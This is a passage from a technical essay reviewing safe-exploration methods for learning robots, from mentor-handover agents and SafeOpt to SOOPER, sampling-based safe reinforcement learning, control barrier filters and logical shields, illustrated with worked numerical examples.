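Their own solution is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They proved that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. They also tested it in a simulated grid of 100 cells with permanent traps, where the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor, while three agents designed for asymptotic optimality explored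 until they fell into traps. In a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen concluded: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He argued that a person or other trusted entity should explore instead.

Mentee explores safely, but acting on a mistaken belief can still lead it to disaster. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address this with an agent that treats a huge loss, −L, as possible even though its real rewards lie between 0 and 1. A long run of good rewards makes the loss seem unlikely in familiar situations. In a new situation the loss seems plausible again, and if the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. They proved that if L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a sufficiently short program can describe before a mentor has caused it.

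This protection makes the agent avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, and no computer can run the agent exactly. It also depends on its mentors for a very long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's fixed schedule for handing over control would leave a mentor in charge about 88% of the time around step 10,000 and about a quarter of the time around step one billion.

### How often a robot has to ask for help

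Mentee and its successor both reason about every computable world, which is impractical for a real robot. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced this with the ability to tell how similar two situations are. At each step their agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. If μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, the probability of getting through all T steps is

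μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent never observes these probabilities. It should come close to the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe while asking the mentor on a shrinking share of steps as T grows.

To make this possible, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*. Writing π^m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, they require that

|μₜ(x, π^m(x)) − μₜ(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

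where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations and L is a constant. In other words, advice from a similar situation is only slightly more dangerous than fresh advice.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. To illustrate their construction with invented numbers, suppose a line of length 1 is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe and which is slightly dangerous, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. A robot takes a million steps at random points on the line and asks for help 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections remain without advice, so the robot guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000. With L = 1, the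 average risk of a wrong action is only 1 in 40,000, but 450,000 such risks add up to about 11 expected catastrophes, and the chance of avoiding them all is around 0.001%.

A robot can ask its mentor for help less and less often if the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning that it belongs to a known class of rules simple enough to identify from examples. A driver who brakes whenever the gap ahead falls below some fixed distance follows a rule with one unknown number, and the right examples quickly narrow it down. In the coin-toss example, the mentor's 10,000 answers are unrelated to one another. The *VC dimension* is one way to measure this difference. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule matching every possible combination of answers, which is 1 for the braking rule and 10,000 for the coin tosses.

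Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for classes of rules with finite VC dimension. Its added risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking for help both approach zero as T grows. The proof also requires the situations to be somewhat spread out, so that they don't keep falling exactly where the robot is unsure. And the robot has to know the class of rules before it starts, which is another piece of prior knowledge.

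### An algorithm that asks in unfamiliar states

In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended this approach to robots that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in worlds where actions can have permanent effects. At each step:

1. The robot observes its state and chooses a provisional action by a weighted vote among candidate policies.
2. It finds the nearest state in its memory for which the mentor advised that same action.
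3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the robot asks the mentor, follows the advice and stores it.
4. Otherwise, it takes the provisional action.
5. On a random share of steps it also asks the mentor as a check, and candidate policies that disagree with the answer lose weight in later votes.

The second step compares only states with the same advice, so a memory of the mentor braking nearby doesn't count as support for accelerating. The distance ε sets how familiar a state must be. Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions, or separate numbers, that describe the state. The number of questions about unfamiliar states then grows in proportion to T^(n/(n+1)), and the number of random checks is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For 10,000 steps, leaving out the constants in the theorem, the figures are:

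| Dimensions | Distance ε | Questions about unfamiliar states | Random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 460 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 2,700 | 5,200 |

The robot has to ask about more unfamiliar states as the number of dimensions grows, because advice has to cover the whole space. To have advice within about ε of every point, it needs roughly 1/ε pieces of advice on a line, 1/ε² on a square and 1/ε⁶ in six dimensions. The algorithm limits this growth by making ε larger, so in six dimensions it relies on advice from states that are much less similar to the robot's current state.

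The random checks determine the total number of questions, which is roughly 1,000 in one dimension and 5,200 in six. In six dimensions, that is about half of all steps, and the share would still be 37% in a run of a million steps. Yet six dimensions are very few for a robot, because an arm with six joints uses all of them for its joint angles and has none left for the positions of objects such as cups.

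The omitted constants raise the limit further. One of them is the greatest distance between visited states, raised to the power n. In a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, this can reach 216. The theorem's limit then exceeds 10,000 questions, so it doesn't restrict how often the robot asks in a run of 10,000 steps. A real robot might ask far less often than the limit allows. Still, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. They suggest that recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. The theorem also assumes that the mentor always answers before the robot has to act, but a busy surgeon or a safety driver may not be able to answer in time.

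### The hope for a general method

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot helicopter that learns to fly. Engineers can program it to override its learned policy and gain height whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They are unlikely to work for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, because nobody could list every possible failure. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a more principled approach, which they expected to simplify even the helicopter's design and reduce "the need for domain-specific engineering". They proposed testing such methods on a varied set of simulated dangers, and eventually hoped to find a single architecture that could learn to avoid catastrophe in all of them.

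"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that a little prior knowledge can often be enough for an agent to avoid dangerous actions as it explores. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

Part of this hope has come true. The five steps of the 2025 algorithm don't mention cars, kitchens or organs, so the same code could in principle run on any robot. But the robot still needs a mentor, a measure of similarity and a set of candidate policies, and these may be quite different for a scalpel and a steering wheel. The methods that Amodei and colleagues discuss have similar needs. One lets a helicopter dive as long as a trusted policy could pull out in time, which requires that policy and a model of how the helicopter flies. Engineers might then not have to write the rule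 about gaining height, which would be a bad rule under a bridge, but they would still have to supply the model and specify which collisions matter.

So a method can be general and still need prior knowledge. The disagreement is about how much of that knowledge people must assemble separately for each setting. If a general-purpose AI model already contained that knowledge and could apply it reliably, the fourth step of the argument would be much weaker.

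### What a designer has to supply

Some robots have to learn when no mentor is available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. They proved that an agent that always follows the policy on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. A cautious agent also fails if every situation is far from anything familiar. It can't find out where the policy works, because acting could be disastrous and abstaining reveals nothing. When situations are more familiar, a cautious agent can learn, provided that it observes the harm it does, can always abstain safely, and gets similar results in similar situations. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* makes three corresponding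 assumptions. A designer therefore has to supply a harm signal, a safe starting behaviour and a bound on how much results can differ between similar situations.

The harm signal should register danger before the damage is irreversible. In the 2023 algorithm, the signal is a function that must stay above zero, such as the extra force a glass could withstand before breaking. A sensor that detects only broken glass would give the robot no warning on its first attempt. In the mentor algorithms, the robot never observes the danger directly, so it relies on advice instead. It therefore can't learn from near misses the way a person becomes careful about food after a bad case of food poisoning.

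A safe starting behaviour protects the robot while it knows least. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shows that an agent can, with high probability, learn without violating a safety constraint if it knows a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and knows how much room. If it knows only that such a policy exists, it can aim to limit the total violation but not to prevent it. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) notes that doing nothing is an obvious safe policy in many applications. It can be dangerous in others, such as when a robot suddenly stops work while carrying a heavy box, an example from Amodei and colleagues, or when a car stops on a motorway.

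The starting behaviour also limits what the robot can discover. According to *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), a robot can't find safe policies that are cut off from its starting ones without trying policies that may be unsafe. A bicycle, for example, is steady on its stand and at speed but wobbles in between. Caution can also interrupt harmless actions. In Wendl and colleagues' method, the robot can switch from a safe policy to the cautious fallback just because it is too uncertain about what will happen next.

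A bound on how abruptly safety can change between similar actions lets a robot draw conclusions about actions it hasn't tried. Suppose a gripper holds a glass with 6 newtons less force than would break it, and this margin changes by at most 2 newtons for each millimetre that the grip moves. The robot can then conclude, without a trial, that every grip less than 3 millimetres away is safe. But if the margin can really change by 4 newtons per millimetre, a grip 2 millimetres away might break the glass even though the robot calculated that it was safe.

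Designers rarely know this bound. SafeOpt, a family of methods that try only settings they predict to be safe, needs a related limit on how sharply results can vary. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the assumption that designers know this limit "a severe limitation" and points to experiments in which a wrong value led to significant safety violations. It proposes using a bound on the rate of change instead, like the one for the gripper. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that this rate is just as hard to estimate, and proposes estimating SafeOpt's limit from data as the robot learns. But data from the actions a robot has safely tried can't by themselves rule out a sudden change among actions it hasn't tried, so any such estimate needs further assumptions about the world.

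## Starting in a known safe region and widening it

If a robot knows one safe action and something about how danger changes between actions, it can use each result to justify trying a slightly bolder action. This is easiest to follow when the robot has only one number to learn.

### Pressing on a material of unknown stiffness

Suppose a robot presses a tool into a soft material and must keep the force at or below 2 newtons. The force equals the stiffness times the depth, and the stiffness could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 newton per millimetre. At the highest stiffness, a depth of 2 mm produces 2 newtons, so the robot goes no deeper than that at first.

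At 2 mm the sensor reads 0.5 newtons, with an error of at most 0.1, so the true force is between 0.4 and 0.6 newtons and the stiffness is between 0.2 and 0.3 newtons per mm. Even at a stiffness of 0.3, the force stays within the 2-newton limit down to 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7 mm, so one press has more than tripled the safe depth. The table continues the example with a true stiffness of 0.25 and sensor readings that are exactly correct, though the robot still allows for an error of 0.1.

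| Press | Depth | Reading | Possible stiffness | New safe depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 mm | 0.50 N | 0.20 to 0.30 | 6.7 mm |
| 2 | 6.7 mm | 1.67 N | 0.24 to 0.27 | 7.5 mm |
| 3 | 7.5 mm | 1.88 N | 0.24 to 0.26 | 7.6 mm |

The robot goes no further than 7.6 mm, although 8 mm would be safe. The measured force at 7.6 mm is 1.9 newtons, and sensor error could mean the true force is already at the limit.

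Now suppose the material has a hard layer 5 mm down, where each further millimetre adds 2 newtons. The first reading is the same, so the robot again concludes that 6.7 mm is safe. But the force there is about 4.6 newtons, more than twice the limit. The robot wrongly assumed that the stiffness was the same at every depth, although its sensor reading and arithmetic were correct.

A weaker assumption would have prevented this. If the robot knows only that the force never rises by more than 2 newtons per millimetre, it has to start at 1 mm. After each press at depth x, it can go to

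x + (2 − 0.1 − reading) / 2.

With accurate readings, it reaches 5.3 mm at 1.9 newtons on the ninth press and stops there. It stays within the limit, but after nine presses it has not got as far as the first robot expected to get in two.

Living tissue can tear as well as stiffen, and the force limit may be too high to prevent tearing. Suppose the material is uniform again but tears at 1.5 newtons, which the tool reaches at 6 mm. The robot tears it without exceeding the 2-newton limit. The tear also changes the material. If the sensor then reads 0.3 newtons at 6.7 mm, a program that used only its latest reading would put the stiffness at no more than 0.06 newtons per mm and accept any depth up to 33 mm. A program that also kept the first reading would find that no stiffness fits both, and could stop.

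### SafeOpt and Gaussian processes

Most robots have to learn a whole curve or surface instead of one number. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting x. The uncertainty is small near settings the robot has tried and grows with distance from them. How fast it grows depends on the *kernel*, a function designers use to specify how similar the results of two settings should be. The true value should lie in the interval μ(x) ± √β σ(x), where a larger β means more caution.

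Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used these intervals to build SafeOpt. The algorithm looks for the setting with the highest score f(x) without ever trying one that scores below a threshold h. It starts with at least one setting that someone knows to be safe. Let ℓ(x) and u(x) be the bottom and top of the interval, d(x, x′) the distance between two settings, and L the most that the score can change per unit of distance. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

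1. It adds to the safe set every setting x′ for which some safe setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
2. It marks the safe settings that might enlarge the set. To find them, it puts the optimistic value u(x) in place of ℓ(x) in the same formula.
3. It marks the safe settings that might be the best, meaning those whose u(x) is at least as high as the highest ℓ in the safe set.
4. It tries the marked setting with the widest interval and updates the Gaussian process.

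The robot that needed nine presses used the first step. Its score was 2 newtons minus the force, with h = 0 and L = 2.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and eventually recommends one within ε of the best it could have reached. It never reaches safe settings that are separated from its starting ones by unsafe ones. Halving ε at least quadruples the number of trials required under the proven bound.

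One of their test problems was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for people with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could cause pain. A standard Gaussian process algorithm with no safety rule did not stay safe in their experiments. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted SafeOpt to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone. This version doesn't need L because it accepts a setting if the lower end of that setting's own interval is above the threshold. Its only assumption about smoothness is therefore the one built into the kernel.

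Searching for new safe settings and searching for the best one can interfere with each other. According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), an algorithm that only tries to expand the safe set will keep sampling near the set's border even after it has stopped growing, and only then sample the inside. If an algorithm looks only for the best setting within the current set, it can stop expanding too early and miss a better one outside. The paper's method therefore alternates between expanding the set and looking for the best setting within it.

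SafeOpt also assumes that a setting stays safe once the algorithm has found it safe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) drops this assumption and widens the safety margin to allow for changes over time. This could help with a material that hardens slowly, but a tear would be too sudden for the method to handle unless the margin were so wide that the robot could hardly move.

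### From single settings to whole policies

In SafeOpt, the robot can try any setting judged safe, whichever one it tried last. A Mars rover's position limits where it can go next, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* also requires that the rover be able to return to the safe set. Its algorithm sends the rover to states that might enlarge that set.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to robots whose movements don't always go as intended. In each round, the method finds the states that look safe in themselves, then removes those from which the robot couldn't return safely, and then those the robot couldn't reach safely. It does this once with pessimistic estimates and once with optimistic ones. More data might show that the states found only in the optimistic set are safe.

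Keeping a list of safe states or settings becomes impractical when the policy is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, instead had the robot learn a model of how its surroundings respond, and used that model to judge whole policies. A new policy π counts as safe if some policy π′ that is already in the safe set satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

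P(π′) is the expected cost of π′ under the worst model that fits the data, D is an upper bound on the difference between the two policies' costs, and d is the budget. This applies SafeOpt's first step to policies instead of settings.

ActSafe works in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy should reduce the model's uncertainty most, and then it pursues reward. As and colleagues proved that this method is safe with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes, provided a Gaussian process describes the surroundings well. But a robot learning to carry cups might not put any on the shelf during the first stage. Wendl and colleagues object that this stage wastes computation and exploration on a policy unrelated to the task, and that performance can be arbitrarily poor while it lasts.

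### SOOPER's check before each action

Wendl and colleagues merged the two stages in a method called SOOPER. SOOPER starts with a cautious fallback policy and widens the set of safe policies while the robot works on its task.

SOOPER keeps a set of plausible models of how the surroundings respond. A model f belongs to the set Fₙ in episode n if, for every state s and action a,

|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙσₙ(s, a),

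and if it also passed this test in all earlier episodes. In the stiffness example, F₀ contains every stiffness from 0.1 to 1, and F₁ every stiffness from 0.2 to 0.3. For a real robot, the first set can come from recorded data or from a simulator with a known limit on its error.

The robot then needs to know how much harm the fallback policy might do if it took over. A cautious answer is the fallback's expected cost in the worst plausible model, but searching through all the models is impractical. SOOPER instead simulates the fallback in the central model μₙ and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

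Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ(c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σₙ(sₜ, aₜ)‖)].

Q(s, a) is the pessimistic cost of taking action a in state s and then following the fallback. ‖σₙ‖ is the overall size of the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the penalty for it. Wendl and colleagues proved that, for a large enough λ, Q is at least as high as the worst-case cost.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to the pessimistic cost of what might follow, and checks that

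c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁ + γᵗQ(sₜ, aₜ) < d.

If so, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes control and keeps it until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 1, the robot has already incurred a cost of 0.4, and Q for its next action is 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the sum is 0.9, so the robot goes ahead. The action adds no cost, but Q for the action after it is 0.7. The sum would be 1.1, so the fallback takes over. The fallback can still be expected to stay within the budget, because the previous check already included its cost from that point on. The same reasoning applies at every step back to the start of the episode, when the fallback is within budget by assumption.

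### Learning to need the fallback less

Between episodes, SOOPER trains its policy inside the learned model, where collisions cause no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the check would have switched to the fallback. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have collected from that point on.

Suppose a car can earn 10 points by driving between some tyres to a goal, while its fallback would take a wide detour and earn 4. A policy that triggers the check on its way to the tyres earns about 4. Training therefore favours a route between the tyres that doesn't trigger the check, if one exists. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do the training because the check enforces the budget. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two tasks, the robot continued to incur high costs because its training no longer included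 a signal that it had triggered the fallback.

SOOPER also adds a bonus to the simulated reward, proportional to ‖σₙ‖, for actions whose results are uncertain. When the robot tries such actions within its budget, the new data rule out some of the plausible models. This makes the worst case less bad, so the robot can go further before the check stops it. The bonus replaces ActSafe's first stage. In a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, too small a bonus left the safe set too narrow, and too large a bonus reduced the reward the robot earned while exploring.

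The safety theorem covers every training episode with probability 1 − δ. A second theorem limits the *regret*, which is the total reward that the robot loses over N episodes because it doesn't yet have the best safe policy. Apart from a constant, the regret is at most

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ, the *maximum information gain*, measures how much there is to learn about the surroundings. If Γ stayed the same, 100 times as many episodes would reduce the average loss per episode to a tenth. But Γ grows as the robot collects data, and doubling it multiplies the bound by 11, which takes 128 times as many episodes to offset. The theorem guarantees that the average loss shrinks to nothing only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N. That is plausible for surroundings that respond smoothly, and much less so for those with abrupt changes such as contact or tearing.

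### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. The fallback had learned with slightly wrong physics, such as the wrong pole length or motor strength, and SOOPER then had to learn with the correct physics. It stayed within its budget throughout training on all five tasks, and on each task, no other method that also stayed within budget throughout training clearly earned more reward. SOOPER also stayed within budget when random disturbances changed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the theory assumes a different kind of noise.

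Another experiment showed that the fallback also helps the robot learn. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a Safety Gym task, which made it harder to find. Robots that had to learn the task from scratch failed to do so in the 200 episodes available. Another robot started with a copy of a policy trained on the larger goal and braked whenever it was in danger. It stayed within its budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

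The physical test used a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motors and in the cameras that tracked the car made this harder. In five repetitions with a fallback from a simulator, SOOPER ended with about twice the fallback's reward and stayed within its safety limit during learning. It also succeeded with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving.

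This is better evidence than simulation alone, because the car's real tyres and delays could have differed from the model in ways nobody had planned for. But the penalty for hitting an obstacle depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little, and the limit applied to the average penalty. Five repetitions are also far too few to show that serious collisions would be rare.

### Checking a sample of models

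SOOPER's penalty can be too cautious, because it adds up uncertainty along the whole route whether or not the uncertainty concerns anything dangerous. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the penalty with a direct test. They draw M models at random from those that the prior knowledge allows, and require the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in every one:

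J_C(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M.

After each episode, the method adjusts any sampled model that lies outside the current confidence interval. The reduction Δ covers the difference between the real environment and the closest sampled model.

They also made exploration a constraint, requiring the policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty in each episode. The robot follows the policy with the highest expected reward if it meets this requirement, and otherwise takes a more informative route. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because there is then little left to learn safely. In a pendulum swing-up task, this method found a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

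The safety theorem requires enough sampled models for at least one to be close to reality. The required number is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − e^(−D(B²/2 + φ))),

where D is the number of dimensions of the state, B limits how far reality can depart from the initial model, and φ is a positive number that grows as "close" becomes stricter. Suppose B is 2 and δ is 0.05. Even if φ were zero, the theorem would require about 8,900 models for a state with four dimensions and 3.6 million for one with seven. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their experiments with Gaussian processes and five in those with neural networks.

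With a sample of only 30 models, the robot stayed within budget while learning to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks. On the race car, in three repetitions of 75 episodes each, the method improved on its initial policy and stayed within a budget that allowed minor contact with the tyres. In further simulations it earned more reward than SOOPER while staying within budget. But most of these results come from approximations that the theorem doesn't cover, as Vignola and colleagues acknowledge for their neural-network version.

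### How far the safe region can grow

A larger safe region lets the robot collect more data, and more data make the model more accurate, which can enlarge the safe region again. Yang and colleagues asked where this process ends. They work with pairs of states and actions, and call a set of pairs a *feasible zone* if the robot can remain inside it forever without breaking a limit. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

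1. It finds the largest feasible zone, counting a pair only if every next state that the model allows is safe.
2. It narrows the model with data from inside that zone. It also removes predictions outside the zone that would require the surroundings to change more abruptly than an assumed limit L permits.

They proved that the zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never increases. On a finite grid, the process eventually reaches an equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model can improve. They also proved that some smoothness assumption is unavoidable. The zone can grow only if the model improves outside it, but all the data come from inside, so an assumption is needed to relate the data to the region outside.

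At the equilibrium, the robot may still be unable to use much of what is safe. In three simulated tasks, the algorithm caused no violations and found 100% of the true feasible zone for an object pushed along a line, 96% for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. Part of the shortfall may come from approximating the second step, which no known method can do exactly in a reasonable time for large problems.

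The results for the object on a line show how much can depend on L. Its true value was 1.73.

| Assumed L | Rounds before stopping | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An estimate 10% too high only slowed the robot down, but with one 16% too high it found almost none of the zone. This happens because each round depends on the one before. If the first data don't show that any new pair is safe, the robot has nowhere new to collect data, and the process stops. There was a similar threshold for how much the robot needed to know at the start. It found the whole zone when it started with an exact model of all states within 2 units of the centre, but only 0.44% of the zone when that radius was 1 unit.

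These tasks had two or three dimensions and coarse grids. The algorithm's computing time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. An arm with six joints and only 20 positions per joint has 64 million states before counting its actions, so the algorithm would need approximations that Yang and colleagues have only outlined.

### What happens when an assumption is wrong

Yang and colleagues advise engineers who don't know L to start with an overestimate and lower it until the robot can do something useful, without going below the true value. But engineers can't tell from the robot's usefulness whether L is still high enough. Yang and colleagues also describe how to estimate L from the steepest changes in recorded data. In the material with a hard layer, every recording from the first 5 mm would show the force rising by 0.25 newtons per millimetre, which is one eighth of the true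 limit.

The methods also need *calibrated* uncertainty, meaning that the true value falls within the stated interval as often as claimed. Suppose the sensor in the stiffness example can be wrong by 0.3 newtons instead of 0.1. A reading of 0.5 newtons at 2 mm could then mean a stiffness of 0.4 newtons per mm, and the supposedly safe depth of 6.7 mm would produce 2.7 newtons. For Gaussian processes, calibration follows from the assumptions about smoothness and noise. SOOPER's experiments and both race-car studies instead used groups of neural networks and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, especially in situations the data don't include.

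Yang and colleagues point out that a robot with a miscalibrated model remains safe if the model's worst prediction is at least as dangerous as reality. For example, a model might predict that a cup will slide to the left, nearer the edge of the table, when it actually slides to the right. Engineers can make errors that overstate the danger more likely by increasing the penalty λ. In the task with the cart and pole, a larger λ made SOOPER keep to its budget more consistently but earn less reward.

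A safe fallback has to exist before learning starts, and SOOPER's has to stay within budget under every model in the initial set. This is harder when the designers allow for more uncertainty. If the stiffness could be anything up to 20 newtons per millimetre, the only safe first press would be 0.1 mm deep, and a robot whose sensor has an error of 0.1 newtons might learn very little from it. Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER with three fallbacks that differed in how cautious they were in one Safety Gym task, and it reached a similar final reward from all three. But all three were safe to begin with, and the guarantee depends on that. Training in simulation can produce a fallback, and a control barrier function can correct single actions without handing the rest of the episode to a fallback, but both need prior knowledge.

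Finally, the theorems rely on resets. Yang and colleagues assume that someone can place the robot in any state at the start of a trial. SOOPER and the method with sampled models assume that episodes end and the robot begins again from a similar starting point. This is possible with a toy car, which someone can return to its starting line, but not with material that has torn. In SOOPER the reset also ends the fallback's control, so a household robot that was never reset would follow its fallback indefinitely after the first handover. Both Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues leave learning without resets as an open problem. Engineers could start a new episode whenever the robot returned to its dock, but this would also renew its budget, so a robot that docked more often could do more harm in a day.

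## Correcting unsafe actions before the robot takes them

In SOOPER, the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode after one risky proposal. A *safety filter* can instead correct a single action and let the learning policy choose the next one. It passes each proposed action to the motors or replaces it with a safe one. The filter can stay the same even if the policy is a neural network that changes every few minutes, and engineers can check the filter without understanding the network.

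A filter also has to catch actions that break no limit now but make a later breach unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safe control. Barrier functions, logical shields, reachability analysis and predictive filters are all meant to detect such actions, but need different kinds of prior knowledge.

### The control barrier condition

A control barrier function, h, is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter could keep the robot inside by never letting h fall, but Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, call this too restrictive, because the robot could then never move closer to danger at all. The usual condition lets h fall, but more slowly as it gets closer to zero:

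dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a rate constant that engineers choose. If h fell as fast as this permits, it would follow h(0)e^(−κt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A robot that starts inside the safe region and always meets the condition therefore stays inside.

The filter also needs to know how each action affects h. For many robots, the state s changes at the rate F(s) + G(s)a, where F is the motion that happens without any action, such as falling, and G is the effect of the action a. If the policy proposes aₚ, the filter solves

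minimise ‖a − aₚ‖²

subject to ∇h(s)·(F(s) + G(s)a) ≥ −κh(s),

where ∇h is the gradient of h, which gives its rate of change in each direction. The solution is the safe action nearest to the proposed one. This kind of problem is a *quadratic program*, and a computer can usually solve a small one many times a second.

Suppose a robot arm is 0.5 m from a person and must stay at least 0.1 m away, so h is 0.4 m. If the person stands still and the arm approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v. With κ at 1 per second, the condition is −v ≥ −0.4, so the arm may approach at no more than 0.4 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.4 m/s. If the policy also proposes moving sideways at 0.3 m/s, the filter leaves that part unchanged, because sideways motion doesn't change the distance at that moment.

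An arm moving as fast as this limit allowed would be about 0.25 m from the person after one second, and could then approach at only 0.15 m/s. A κ of 2 would have allowed the full 0.8 m/s at the start, and a κ of 0.5 would have allowed 0.2 m/s.

This example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. If it is moving at 0.8 m/s and can slow down by only 0.5 m/s each second, it needs 0.64 m to stop but reaches the margin after 0.4 m. The barrier function then has to include the arm's speed as well as its distance. According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the main difficulty with this approach is finding a function for which a robot with limited motors always has a safe action.

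### When the person steps forward

If the person steps toward the arm at 1 m/s, the gap closes at v + 1, so the condition becomes v + 1 ≤ 0.4, or v ≤ −0.6 m/s. The arm has to back away at 0.6 m/s or faster.

A filter that modeled the person as stationary would keep letting the arm approach. If the policy kept proposing 0.8 m/s, the arm would enter the safety margin after about 0.34 seconds and touch the person after about 0.44 seconds, even if the filter updated its limit continuously. The guarantee therefore depends on models of both the person and the arm.

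If engineers assume that the person might approach at 1 m/s at any moment, the arm can move toward the person only from more than 1.1 m away, so it can never hand them a cup. If the arm can retreat at only 0.5 m/s, no filter can guarantee the margin when the person keeps approaching.

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, measured how much such knowledge matters. They used ATACOM, a method that converts every action the policy chooses into a safe one. A simulated robot had to reach a target among obstacles that circled fixed points. The table shows how often it arrived in time without a collision in 1,000 attempts per setting, with ten obstacles.

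| Obstacles' top speed compared with the robot's | Robot knows their exact velocity | Robot estimates it from their positions | Robot assumes they are still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| Equal | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| One and a half times | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even with exact knowledge, the robot could have no safe action left when several obstacles closed in at once. Liu and colleagues suggest using reachability analysis to design better constraints for such cases.

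### Shields built from logical rules

Some limits concern the order and timing of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) expresses such limits in *temporal logic*, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step". A program uses these rules to build a *shield*, which either gives the policy a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice.

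One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. A shield blocks unsafe actions before they are taken. It keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres before the valve could close again.

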